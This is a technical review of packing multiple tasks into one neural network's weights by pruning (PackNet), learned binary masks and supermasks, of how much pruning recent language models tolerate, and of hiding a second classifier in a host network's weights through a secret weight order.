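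The three added tasks are small, with 2,040 to 8,144 training photographs each. Places365 is a harder test, with more training photographs than ImageNet: 1.8 million, showing 365 types of scene. With 75% of the ImageNet network pruned, the packed network's error on Places365 was 46.99%, only 0.64 percentage points above that of a separate network. A network trained on both sets together had a lower error on Places365, 45.98%, but a higher error on ImageNet, 33.49% compared with the packed network's 30.87%. The packed network was also trained for only 10 passes through the Places365 data, while the other two networks had 60 to 90.

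PackNet also worked in DenseNet-121, which has 8.6 million weights compared with VGG-16's 140 million including the output layer. This matters because VGG-16 is known for having many redundant weights, which could have made its results unusually good. Pruning half of DenseNet-121's weights raised its ImageNet error by only 0.04 percentage points. Compared with separate networks, error was 2.1 points higher for birds, 2.4 points higher for cars and slightly lower for flowers. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest that a full network overfits the small set of flower photographs, and that training fewer weights reduces this.

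### Why later tasks depend on earlier ones

In a later task, each neuron adds up its inputs multiplied by both the frozen weights from earlier tasks and the new weights, so the new weights only have to supply what the earlier features lack. This helps explain how a bird classifier could work well with only 5% of the network to itself.

The earlier features are not enough on their own, since training only a new output layer gave high errors. Mallya and Lazebnik found that training the free weights in the fully connected layers near the output helped somewhat, but training those in the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns earlier in the network, helped much more.

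Each task depends on the tasks trained before it, but not on those added later. Adding the bird task does not affect ImageNet, but the bird model cannot run without the ImageNet weights, and changing those weights later would disturb it. The bird model also has to use all of the ImageNet weights, including any that are unhelpful, because its mask cannot switch off individual weights from an earlier task. The fourth task in the budget is allotted 10.5% of the weights but runs on 68.4%, so its allotment is a poor guide to how large a separate network it would need.

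A more recent method, described in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026), also freezes each task's weights but lets later training adjust the output layers of similar earlier tasks.

### Order effects and whole filters

Tasks added later do worse because fewer weights are left to train. In a network trained on ImageNet and then pruned by half, the error on classifying cars was 16.00% when that task was added first, 18.34% when second and 19.91% when third. Mallya and Lazebnik recommend starting with the most difficult or least related task.

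Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, repeated the test with five added tasks, including identifying painters from their paintings and objects from sketches. They added the tasks in one order and then in reverse. The error on sketches was 24.88% when that task was added first and 28.62% when it was added fifth. For birds, the error rose from 22.30% to 29.69%. Flowers came third in both orders, and the error on that task hardly changed.

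In this test, the fifth task kept about 4% of the network. In the 90% pruning experiment, the bird task kept a similar share, 5%, and lost only 0.6 points, so the number of weights a task keeps cannot explain the whole increase. Which weights are available to the task probably matters too. The first added task can train half the network, whereas the fifth can train only 16% and must also work with the frozen weights of the four tasks before it. *Piggyback* proposes learning a separate mask for each task over weights that never change, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter.

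PackNet also needs a separate pass through the network for each task, because the same neuron outputs different values under different masks. Removing whole filters (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) would avoid this. If the old filters take no input from the new ones, a single pass can serve every task.

When Mallya and Lazebnik removed whole filters instead of individual weights, they could remove only about 30% without a substantial loss on ImageNet. Of the 4,000 filters they removed, 3,730 were in the fully connected layers, so pruning freed too little room in the convolutional layers. The error on bird classification was 35.73%, barely better than with a new output layer alone, compared with 24.23% when they removed individual weights.

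Language models also keep more of their ability when pruning removes individual weights rather than channels or whole layers. After Xu and colleagues retrained their half-pruned models, average accuracy was 68.1% for those pruned by individual weights, 66.3% for channels and 64.4% for whole layers.

### Freezing and reuse in transformers

Freezing most of a transformer does not protect earlier tasks if training can still change weights that they use. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting fell markedly only when more than 95% of the weights stayed fixed. With 86.5% or 93% fixed, the models forgot almost as much as they did under full fine-tuning. PackNet can train a much larger share because the network has already been trained to do the old task without those weights, and the old task's mask leaves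 them out whenever that task is run.

Later tasks can reuse much of a transformer, as they do in PackNet. In a test of GPT-2 on four tasks, average accuracy was 67.1% with all the original weights frozen and 70.1% with full fine-tuning.

Several recent methods store new tasks outside the original weights. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) adds new weights to the model and trains only those. This worked as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks and preserved almost all of the original knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes reduced accuracy on the original material to nearly zero. On harder mathematical questions, a version that also trained some of the original weights did better.

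A network that grows with each new task needs more storage, and pruning can limit that growth. *Pruned Adaptation Modules* (2026) gives each task its own module and removes the module's weakest channels after one pass through the training data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) instead prunes the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. It keeps most of the large changes but may discard those that are also large relative to the original weight, since these seem more likely to cause forgetting.

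### How much recent language models can spare

Pruning can make room for new tasks only if the network still performs almost as well after losing many of its weights. *Compressing BERT* (2020), an early study, found that Google's language model BERT could lose 30% to 40% of its weights without performing worse. PackNet removed 50% to 75% of the weights from image networks. Some recent language models can lose half their weights with little effect on performance, even without retraining, but most perform much worse once about 70% are removed, unless training continues.

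In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed weights gradually while training continued, choosing those whose removal they expected to raise the loss least. The table compares the resulting perplexities with those from SparseGPT without retraining.

| Weights removed | LLaMA-2-7B, no retraining | LLaMA-2-7B, retrained | LLaMA-2-13B, retrained | Qwen3-8B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
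| None | 5.47 | 5.47 | 4.88 | 6.93 |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.52 | 6.64 | 9.00 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 11.60 | 10.04 | 13.49 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 13.48 | 12.72 | 16.08 |

Retraining helps a great deal, but the host still performs substantially worse than it did before pruning. With 70% of its weights removed, LLaMA-2-13B had a higher perplexity than the intact LLaMA-2-7B. Freeing that many weights would therefore raise perplexity more than switching to a model about half the size.

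Longer training may reduce the number of weights that can be removed from a model with little loss. Xu and colleagues' comparison of two training lengths suggested this, and so does *GPTailor* (2025), which removed layers from two generations of Meta's models. Llama-2 7B kept 92.2% of its performance, while Llama-3 8B, trained on seven times as much text, kept less. *GPTailor* attributes the difference to Llama-3 using its weights more efficiently and storing knowledge more densely across them. However, the two models also differ in design.

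A controlled experiment supports the same idea indirectly. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. They did not test pruning, which also changes the weights.

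By contrast, an older paper, *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023), found that BERT became easier to prune when it was trained on more data. The type of training data may also matter. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), models trained first on formal logical derivations lost 14.4% of their accuracy on simple tasks when pruning removed 40% of the weights, while models with ordinary training lost 24.7%.

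Differences between model families can be larger than any of these effects. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest 30% of the weights from 14 recent models without retraining them. The loss on worked mathematics solutions rose by 0.01 in OLMo-3-32B and by 4.04 in Gemma-3-27B, an increase that multiplies perplexity by more than 50. Larger Qwen3 models generally tolerated pruning better than smaller ones, but Gemma-3-27B tolerated it much worse than Gemma-3-12B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that no single property, including size and training length, accounts for the differences.

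The rule for choosing which weights to remove can also make a model appear to have less spare capacity than it does. When Cheng and colleagues removed half of Gemma-3-4B's weights, choosing them by size alone, the loss on mathematics rose by 7.00. It rose by only 0.48 with Wanda, which also considers the strength of each weight's input, although Wanda left the embedding table intact.

A network can tolerate pruning even if the removed weights were in use, because other parts of the network can compensate for them. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied this in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and disabled attention heads that help to retrieve "Mary". In each model, those heads had contributed 0.5 to the right name's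 scoring margin over the wrong one. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the entire loss, but in the 12-billion-parameter model the margin still fell by about 0.38. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models lost less on average, which suggests that greater overall slack does not necessarily protect every skill.

The damage from pruning also depends on the task. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) fits the share of a model's score that survives pruning to the formula *P*(1 − *r*)^*α*, where *r* is the share of weights removed and *P* and *α* depend on the task. The fitted values imply that models with half their weights removed keep about 82% of their score on reasoning tests but only 27% on answering questions about a text. The reasoning tests are multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the difference.

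Average scores can hide other failures. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), Qwen models specialised for mathematics and programming increasingly failed to end their answers properly once pruning exceeded 15% to 20%. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), Zhang and Lange tested models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices. Pruned models lost details, such as which device to control, before they lost the general intent, and heavily pruned ones could start refusing valid requests. Mixture-of-experts models tolerated much more pruning than the others.

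## Binary masks that select a different network for each task

A single set of frozen weights can serve any number of tasks if each task has its own mask, which switches off the weights the task does not need. On five added image tasks, masks were about as accurate as separate networks and used less than a fifth of the storage. Unlike PackNet, the methods below learn the mask and never change the weights, so one task cannot use up weights another needs. However, the masks are side information, and their total size grows with every task. In this section, capacity means the number of tasks that fit in a given amount of storage, including the masks.

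### How training finds a mask

Training adjusts numbers in small steps, but a mask entry can only be 1 or 0. Mallya and colleagues therefore give every weight a score, which can take any value. Training works as follows:

1. A weight's mask entry is 1 if its score is at least a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise.
2. The network multiplies each weight by its mask entry and computes its output and loss.
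3. The training program computes how the loss would change if each mask entry rose slightly. For a weight *w* that multiplies an input *x*, this gradient is *δwx*, where *δ* is the gradient for the neuron's output.
4. The program adjusts the score as if it were the mask entry. This is an approximation, but the true gradient would be useless, because a tiny change in a score hardly ever crosses the threshold.
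5. After training, the owner keeps the mask and discards the scores.

For example, suppose a neuron has the weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) and all four inputs are 1. Its output is 1.5, but the correct output for the new task is 2, and the loss is (output − 2)². Every score starts at 0.01 and the threshold is 0.005, as in Mallya and colleagues' experiments, so all four weights are on at first. The gradient for the output is 2 × (1.5 − 2) = −1, which makes the gradients for the mask entries −0.1, −0.9, 0.5 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.02, the scores become 0.012, 0.028, 0 and 0.03. Only the third is below the threshold, so the mask becomes (1, 1, 0, 1) and the output is 2.

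The gradient in step 3 does not depend on whether the weight is on, so training can turn a weight back on later if it would then help. But a mask cannot enlarge a weight or change its sign, so with these inputs no mask can produce an output above 2 or below −0.5.

The starting scores affect the results. Mallya and colleagues got poor results when random starting scores switched off half the weights. *Self-Masking Networks for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Taboada Warmerdam, Caron and Asano, 2024) showed that the exact threshold and starting score matter less than they seem to, because moving both by the same amount leaves every mask unchanged, and scaling the scores has the same effect as changing the learning rate. The proof assumes that training does not also shrink the scores at each step, as some training methods do.

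Some methods keep a fixed share of the weights, those with the highest scores, instead of using a threshold. That share has to suit the task. When Taboada Warmerdam and colleagues trained masks without labels and kept half the weights, accuracy on flowers was 40.3%, compared with 92.0% for the threshold method. Accuracy rose to 90.3% when they kept the same share as the threshold method.

### Masks over a pretrained network

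Mallya and colleagues started with VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and learned a mask and a new output layer for each of five tasks. The table gives the percentage of images each version misclassified.

| Task | New output layer only | Mask | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 36.49 | 20.99 | 21.30 |
| Cars | 54.66 | 11.87 | 12.49 |
| Flowers | 20.01 | 7.19 | 7.35 |
| Paintings (artist) | 49.53 | 29.91 | 29.84 |
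| Sketches | 58.53 | 22.70 | 23.54 |

The network and its five masks take up 621 megabytes, while six separate networks take up 3,222. The network performs as well as before on its original task, because its weights stay the same and it runs that task without a mask. Masks did slightly better than separate networks on four of the five new tasks, perhaps because they allow fewer changes and so reduce overfitting. On Places365, a much larger set of scenes, a mask had an error of 46.71%, compared with 46.35% for a separate network trained at least three times as long.

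Masks worked less well in deeper networks. In ResNet-50, they had a higher error than separate networks on all five tasks, by 0.9 points for sketches and 4.3 for paintings. In DenseNet-121, the gap for paintings was 6.0 points. Part of the cause is batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's output using averages from training. Switching off weights changes those averages. When Mallya and colleagues also let each task adjust its own rescaling, which added about a megabyte of storage, the gap for paintings shrank to 1.5 points in ResNet-50 and 2.3 in DenseNet-121.

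Taboada Warmerdam and colleagues compared masks with full fine-tuning on eight classification tasks. Accuracy with masks averaged about two percentage points lower in ResNet-18 and 3.6 points lower in ResNet-50, where scene recognition accuracy was 48.2% with masks and 62.3% with fine-tuning. In a CLIP transformer, masks averaged one point higher, though the fine-tuning results came from earlier papers.

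A mask can only select from what the base already contains, so the choice of base has a large effect. Mallya and colleagues trained masks over three versions of ResNet-50, with these errors:

| Task | ImageNet base | Places365 base | Random base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 18.41 | 28.50 | 66.24 |
| Cars | 10.38 | 13.70 | 77.79 |
| Flowers | 5.23 | 10.92 | 71.17 |
| Paintings (artist) | 28.67 | 31.24 | 64.74 |
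| Sketches | 20.09 | 23.17 | 43.75 |

ImageNet covers animals, plants and many kinds of object, whereas Places365 shows only scenes. A mask over the ImageNet base had an error of 45.17% on Places365, about the same as a network trained on Places365 (45.39%). But a mask over the Places365 base had an error of 32.56% on ImageNet, compared with 23.84% for a network trained on ImageNet.

### Masks over random weights

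Even a network with random weights contains subnetworks that perform well, and training can find them by learning only a mask. Wortsman and colleagues used such masks, called supermasks, to store many tasks in one network. In their network, all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude, and their signs are random. These weights don't have to be stored, because a program can regenerate them from a short seed.

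Their largest test used a ResNet-50 and divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100 tasks of ten classes each. The user told the network which task to perform. Sparser masks keep fewer weights and take up less space.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Storage (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 92.55 | 10,223 |
| Supermasks, least sparse | 89.58 | 195 |
| Supermasks, sparser | 88.68 | 101 |
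| Supermasks, sparsest | 86.37 | 66 |
| BatchEnsemble | 81.50 | 125 |

The least sparse masks lowered accuracy by three percentage points and reduced storage by 98%. With the settings in the middle row, 100 tasks fit into about the space of one ordinary ResNet-50. Wortsman and colleagues estimate that applying a mask adds only about 1% to the time the network takes to process an image.

These results look much better than those for Mallya and colleagues' random base, which misclassified two thirds of the bird photographs. The tasks here were probably easier, since each had ten classes and about 13,000 training photographs, whereas the bird task had 200 species and 6,000 photographs. Wortsman and colleagues also chose their random weights, and the rule for selecting among them, to suit masking.

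Training each mask separately makes no use of what was learned for other tasks, which Mallya and colleagues list as a drawback. Wortsman and colleagues partly solved this by starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones. In a test with 20 tasks of five classes each, this raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.66%. Separate networks reached 91.62% but needed 36 times the storage.

### Choosing a mask from the network's confidence

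If the user does not name the task, the network's confidence can act as the selector, since the right mask should give a more confident answer than the wrong ones. Wortsman and colleagues measure confidence by entropy. For a list of probabilities *p*, this is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*). It is 3.3 bits if ten classes are equally likely and zero if one class is certain. The task with the most confident answer is found in four steps:

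1. Average all *k* masks, so that each has a share of 1/*k* in the blend.
2. Run the image through the network with this blended mask and compute the entropy of the output.
3. For each mask, compute how the entropy would change if that mask's share rose slightly.
4. Choose the mask that would lower the entropy fastest, and run the image again with that mask alone.

This method takes one run and one gradient calculation, whereas trying 2,500 masks one by one would take 2,500 runs. The gradient calculation still has to read every mask.

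Wortsman and colleagues tested binary masks on 2,500 shuffled-digit tasks in their small digit network. The network had to identify the task from a single image, and choosing the wrong task counted as an error. Accuracy was 93.45%, compared with 94.71% for separate networks, so sharing the network and having to choose the mask lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points in total.

The method works much better if the network has spare outputs beyond the ten needed for each task's classes. In the larger network with 250 tasks, accuracy was 57.0% with 25 outputs and 95.7% with 200. Training with a given mask lowers the spare outputs for that task's images but not for other tasks' images, so they help to identify the right mask. Using the spare outputs directly, instead of the entropy, raised accuracy with 25 outputs to 88.2%.

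Choosing the right mask takes more evidence when the tasks are similar. To tell the rotated-digit tasks apart, Wortsman and colleagues used 128 images at a time and ruled out half the remaining masks at each step. Accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 98.0% for separate networks.

The network can learn without a signal that a new task has begun. If no mask is clearly the best, the training program treats the task as new and creates another mask. On the shuffled digits, this method reached 92.5% accuracy after 2,500 tasks.

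Choosing a mask by the network's confidence is less reliable on harder tasks. Wortsman and colleagues report that this method fails when a network is overconfident with the wrong mask, and their successful tests of it all used handwritten digits. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) describes a variant that trains supermasks together with a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the user does not have to name the task.

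### How much information a mask holds

Mallya and colleagues write that an unlimited number of tasks can share one base, but the storage needed for masks grows with the number of tasks. The base weights in Wortsman and colleagues' network aren't learned, so almost all the learned information is in the masks. The small network with 500 outputs has 315,200 weights, which would take up 1.3 megabytes at four bytes each. At one bit per weight, 2,500 masks take up 98.5 megabytes, 78 times as much.

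Masks can hold many more tasks than random keys because each mask adds its own storage, whereas keys put all the learned information into shared weights of a fixed size. With 250 shuffled-digit tasks in the small network, accuracy was 36.7% with keys and 93.6% with masks.

Using masks instead of separate networks reduces storage by a constant factor of 32, or 16 if the networks use 16 bits per weight. One mask over *N* weights can hold at most *N* bits of new information, about half of what Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored in the same number of trained weights. Masks therefore suit tasks that mostly reuse what the base network can already do.

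A mask that switches off only a few weights, or nearly all of them, holds less than one bit per weight. If a mask switches off *z* of *N* weights, the number of possible masks is the number of ways to choose *z* items from *N*. The logarithm of that number is approximately *N* · *H*(*p*) bits, where *p* = *z*/*N* and

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This formula gives the entropy of a single mask entry, which is 1 bit when half the weights are off, 0.47 bits when 10% are off and 0.08 bits when 1% are off. The entropy is the same if those percentages are on instead. The table applies the formula to the masks that Mallya and colleagues learned for VGG-16, where an uncompressed mask takes up 16.8 megabytes.

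| Task | Weights switched off | Bits per weight | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 4.5% | 0.27 | 4.4 |
| Birds | 14.1% | 0.59 | 9.8 |
| Cars | 17.0% | 0.66 | 11.0 |
| Sketches | 27.2% | 0.84 | 14.1 |
| Paintings (artist) | 34.1% | 0.93 | 15.5 |
| Places365 | 43.5% | 0.99 | 16.5 |

Ideal compression would shrink the first five masks from 84 megabytes to about 55. Compressing each layer separately could shrink them further, because the masks switch off more weights in later layers. Tasks that differ more from ImageNet need larger changes and so more information, although the share of weights switched off also depends on the threshold.

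Wortsman and colleagues' masks for the 100 ImageNet tasks are sparse in the opposite sense, with most weights off. The least sparse masks are 1.95 megabytes each, and their program records the position of each active weight as a 16-bit number, so a mask can keep at most about a million of the network's 25.6 million weights, or 4%. By the formula, an ideal code would need at most 0.75 megabytes per mask.

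Compressing the masks has had mixed results. Taboada Warmerdam and colleagues compressed masks to about 1/79 of the size of a full copy of the network, compared with 1/32 uncompressed. *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks* (2023) used Huffman coding, which gives common patterns shorter codes. Over 40 tasks, the total size of the masks grew more slowly than the number of tasks, possibly because tasks reused many of the same weights. But *The Solution for the sequential task continual learning track* (2024), a competition report, found that Huffman coding saved too little space and took too much computation. Instead, it packed the entries of up to 32 masks into one 32-bit number per weight, so 32 masks take up as much space as one model.

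Wortsman and colleagues also tried to stop the storage from growing by putting the masks into a Hopfield network, a type of memory that stores patterns in a table of fixed size. The table defines an energy for every possible pattern, and each stored pattern has lower energy than similar patterns. To retrieve a mask, the program starts from the average of all the stored masks and adjusts it in small steps. The early steps mainly make the masked network's output more confident, and the later ones mainly lower the energy, which moves the result towards a stored mask.

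The table needs *d*² numbers for a mask with *d* entries, or about 99 billion for a mask over all 315,200 weights of the small digit network. Wortsman and colleagues therefore masked the outputs of neurons instead of individual weights, which gives far fewer entries. In their test on five tasks, each of which was to tell two digits apart, about 30 steps recovered the right mask, and accuracy averaged 97.4% over 20 runs. A table of fixed size can store only a limited number of masks, but five tasks are too few to reveal the limit.

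### Masks in language and vision-language models

A full mask needs a lot of storage compared with other ways of adapting a language model. For an 8.9-gigabyte base model with 16 bits per weight, a mask with one bit per weight would take up about 556 megabytes, 11 times as much as one of the LoRA adapters that *UniCompress* describes for a base of that size. A mask can be about as small as such an adapter only if it is very sparse or covers a small part of the model.

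Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, masked only four neighbouring layers and switched off a tenth of the weights in them. By the entropy formula, such a mask for Llama-2-7B holds about 47 megabytes. They applied masks after ordinary fine-tuning, to see whether removing weights could improve a model further. In one experiment, they fine-tuned each model on mathematics, programming and following instructions together, and then learned a separate mask for each subject:

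| Test | Llama-2-7B | With mask | Llama-3.1-8B | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 45.5 | 45.9 | 72.7 | 73.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 8.1 | 8.4 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 31.5 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
| Following instructions | 43.6 | 46.1 | 60.0 | 62.3 |

The gains are small. The 1.9-point gain on the 164-problem programming test amounts to about three more solutions. But the masks raised every score in the table, whereas random masks and further fine-tuning on the same data lowered them all. The choice of layers may have favoured the masks, because Zhang and colleagues chose them by comparing scores in trial runs and list no separate data for this.

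When the starting points were instead models fine-tuned on one subject each, the largest gain was in following instructions, where Qwen3-14B's score rose from 70.3 to 76.8. This version saves no storage because each subject has its own base model. Masks that covered the whole model gave mixed results. On school mathematics, the score rose from 46.9 to 49.0 for Llama-2-7B but fell from 77.0 to 74.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

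A mask for one subject can also worsen performance on others. In a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to follow instructions, one such mask lowered the programming score from 50.0 to 44.5. This does not matter if the selector removes the mask before the model does other work.

Masks can replace fine-tuning in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) froze four small language models and learned masks for them and for the layers that connect them to an image-processing network. The table shows the results for binary masks on questions about what pictures show and about text in pictures.

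| Language model | Weights switched off | Pictures, fine-tuned | Pictures, mask | Text, fine-tuned | Text, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05% | 57.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1% | 56.9 | 57.5 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 3% | 60.2 | 61.5 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 0.1% | 61.2 | 62.1 | 56.1 | 56.6 |

The mask has to turn off the right share of the weights. With 0.1% off instead of 0.05%, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 53.0 on questions about pictures, well below full fine-tuning.

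The same model scored 5.7 on those questions before adaptation. The mask that raised this score to 59.1 contains about 0.4 megabytes of information by the entropy formula, even if it covers all half a billion weights. Such a small mask is unlikely to have added much knowledge. The unadapted model also scored 3.2% on multiple-choice science questions, far below chance, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected format.

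Zhang and colleagues used soft masks, with entries anywhere between 0 and 1, for their main results. These also outperformed full fine-tuning, in models with up to 14 billion weights. But a soft mask stored at 16 bits per entry takes up as much space as a second 16-bit model. Learning masks also saves little memory during training if they cover most of the model, because each masked weight needs its own score. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, learning a mask took 55.1 gigabytes, compared with 61.2 for full fine-tuning.

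When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the soft masks suppressed a similar share of the weights and performed about equally well, but the individual weights they suppressed differed. Evidently, many different masks can work for the same task. If this is also true of binary masks, the entropy formula overstates the information that a task needs, because it measures the information needed to specify one particular mask when any of many would work.

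## Training a second, secret network into the same weights

An image network can hold a second classifier in its weights, with each of the two scoring within about half a percentage point of a network trained only for its task. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) measured this in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*. Their second network uses the host's weights in a different order, and a secret determines that order. The order acts as a random key, and the secret is so short that it adds almost nothing to the storage, so nearly everything the networks learn has to fit into the shared weights. In this section, capacity means the number of networks that one set of weights can hold at a given accuracy.

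### Two to four tasks

Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million weights, and four sets of small pictures: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle), CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), house numbers, and German traffic signs. They trained every pair of tasks together, then all four at once, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For the pairs, this is each task's worst result across its three pairs.

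| Networks in the weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94.45 | 75.14 | 97.94 | 97.61 |
| Two (worst pair) | 94.00 | 75.15 | 97.74 | 97.25 |
| Four | 93.83 | 74.89 | 97.73 | 97.52 |
| One, group normalisation | 93.35 | 68.22 | 97.87 | 97.83 |
| Two (worst pair), group normalisation | 92.48 | 68.82 | 96.95 | 97.54 |
| Four, group normalisation | 90.04 | 65.81 | 96.75 | 97.11 |

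Most of the differences in the first three rows are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The clearest exception is CIFAR-10 with four networks, where accuracy fell by 0.62 points.

Accuracy fell further in the lower half of the table, where the networks used group normalisation. With four networks, it fell by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. Group normalisation computes its averages afresh from each picture, so it has no stored averages to keep separate. The networks in the upper half used batch normalisation, and each had its own set of the numbers that rescale its neurons' outputs. Some of the good result there may therefore come from this small amount of extra information. Mallya and colleagues' masks also worked better when each task had its own rescaling. But changing the normalisation affects more than storage, since even a single network did much worse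 on CIFAR-100 with group normalisation.

Guo and colleagues also changed the house-number task so that the network had to output the digit as a quantity instead of choosing among ten classes. This network's accuracy was 95.82% alone, 95.68% when the weights also held a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 94.04% when they held a traffic-sign classifier. That drop of 1.8 points is the largest for any pair. The classifiers that shared weights with this network each scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher than they did alone.

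These tasks are small for a network with 25.6 million weights. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, and a complete list of their labels contains only about 200,000 bits. The results show that a network much larger than its task needs has room for several such tasks. They provide little evidence about what would happen in a network whose host task already used nearly all its capacity.

### Ten networks and the 1/*K* rule

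To measure how accuracy changes as more networks are added, Guo and colleagues put up to ten networks into the same weights. All ten learned the same task, but each used the weights in a different order, so they could not directly use features the others had learned. With ten networks, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, which has fewer than half as many weights, lost more accuracy throughout, which is consistent with the networks using spare capacity.

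The ten networks also made different mistakes. When Guo and colleagues averaged the predictions of all the networks in one set of weights, accuracy rose by about as much as it does with separately trained networks. With two or three networks, the combined predictions were about as accurate as those of the same number of full-size separate networks, which need two or three times the storage. With five or ten, the combined predictions were less accurate, because each network was weaker.

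Guo and colleagues then asked how large a share of the weights each network effectively has. For comparison, they used hashed networks, which Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick*. In a hashed network, many connections share the same stored number, and a fixed random rule determines which ones. In one example, four inputs feed four hidden neurons, which feed two outputs. The network has 16 + 8 = 24 connections but stores only six numbers, three for each layer. An ordinary network with six weights and the same inputs and outputs would have room for only one hidden neuron.

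A hashed ResNet-50 with a tenth of the usual storage shares 2.56 million numbers among its 25.6 million connections. Guo and colleagues found that each of *K* networks packed into one ResNet-50 was about as accurate as a hashed ResNet-50 with 1/*K* of the usual storage. This held on both image datasets for every *K* they tried up to ten.

The agreement makes sense because each stored number is used about ten times in both cases. The hashed network uses it for about ten unrelated connections in one network, while the packed weights use it for one connection in each of ten networks. Either way, training has to find one value that works for all ten uses. The result also fits the counting argument that unrelated models have to divide the information capacity of the weights between them.

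The comparison tests the 1/*K* rule only roughly. A network with a tenth of the stored numbers lost so little accuracy that one with a ninth or a twelfth would probably have scored almost the same. Harder tasks, where accuracy depends more on size, would test the rule more precisely.

A network with 1/*K* of the weights also performs better than that fraction suggests, because a hashed network usually outperforms an ordinary network of the same storage size. Chen and colleagues got their best results by spreading a fixed set of numbers over a network eight to 16 times larger. *In defense of parameter sharing for model-compression* (2023) reports that random sharing preserved accuracy better than pruning to the same size, even when the pruning method chose carefully which weights to keep. A packed network keeps all its neurons and connections, and loses only the ability to set each weight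 independently.

### How much information an order contains

The 1/*K* rule applies when the order is arbitrary. If someone can choose any order to suit the task, the order itself can encode a whole model, and the shared weights don't need to contain any information about that task.

Guo and colleagues demonstrated this with a control experiment. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 only, so that its weights held no second model. Separately, they trained another network on CIFAR-10. They then rearranged the first network's weights to match the second network's as closely as possible. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93.35% for a network trained on them. Starting from other innocent networks gave similar results:

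| Original task of the rearranged network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 95.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 93.02 |
| House numbers | 91.46 | – |
| Traffic signs | 89.51 | 93.45 |
| None (trained directly on the new task) | 93.35 | 97.87 |

For example, suppose a neuron in the target network has the weights (0.31, −0.52, 0.08), and the innocent network contains the values −0.49, 0.11 and 0.29. Reordering these as (0.29, −0.49, 0.11) gives a close copy. With tens of thousands of weights per layer, a suitable value is nearly always available, provided the two layers contain a similar mix of large and small weights.

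Trained networks do seem to have similar mixes of weight values. Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, sorted each neuron's weights by size in a trained VGG-16 and found that neurons in the same layer then looked almost identical. They concluded that training encodes most of what it does in the positions of the weights rather than their exact values. To test this, they trained small image networks only by rearranging the random starting weights within each neuron, so the values themselves never changed. Two of these networks reached about 78% and 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training usually did slightly better.

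The number of possible orders shows how much information this involves. One layer of ResNet-50 has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights, which can be arranged in 36,864! ways, or about 10^152,336. Specifying one of these arrangements takes

log₂(36,864!) ≈ 506,000 bits

Recording a freely chosen order takes nearly 14 bits per weight, whereas a mask takes at most one. For this layer, the order takes up about 63 kilobytes, almost as much as the 74 kilobytes that a second copy of the layer would need at 16 bits per weight.

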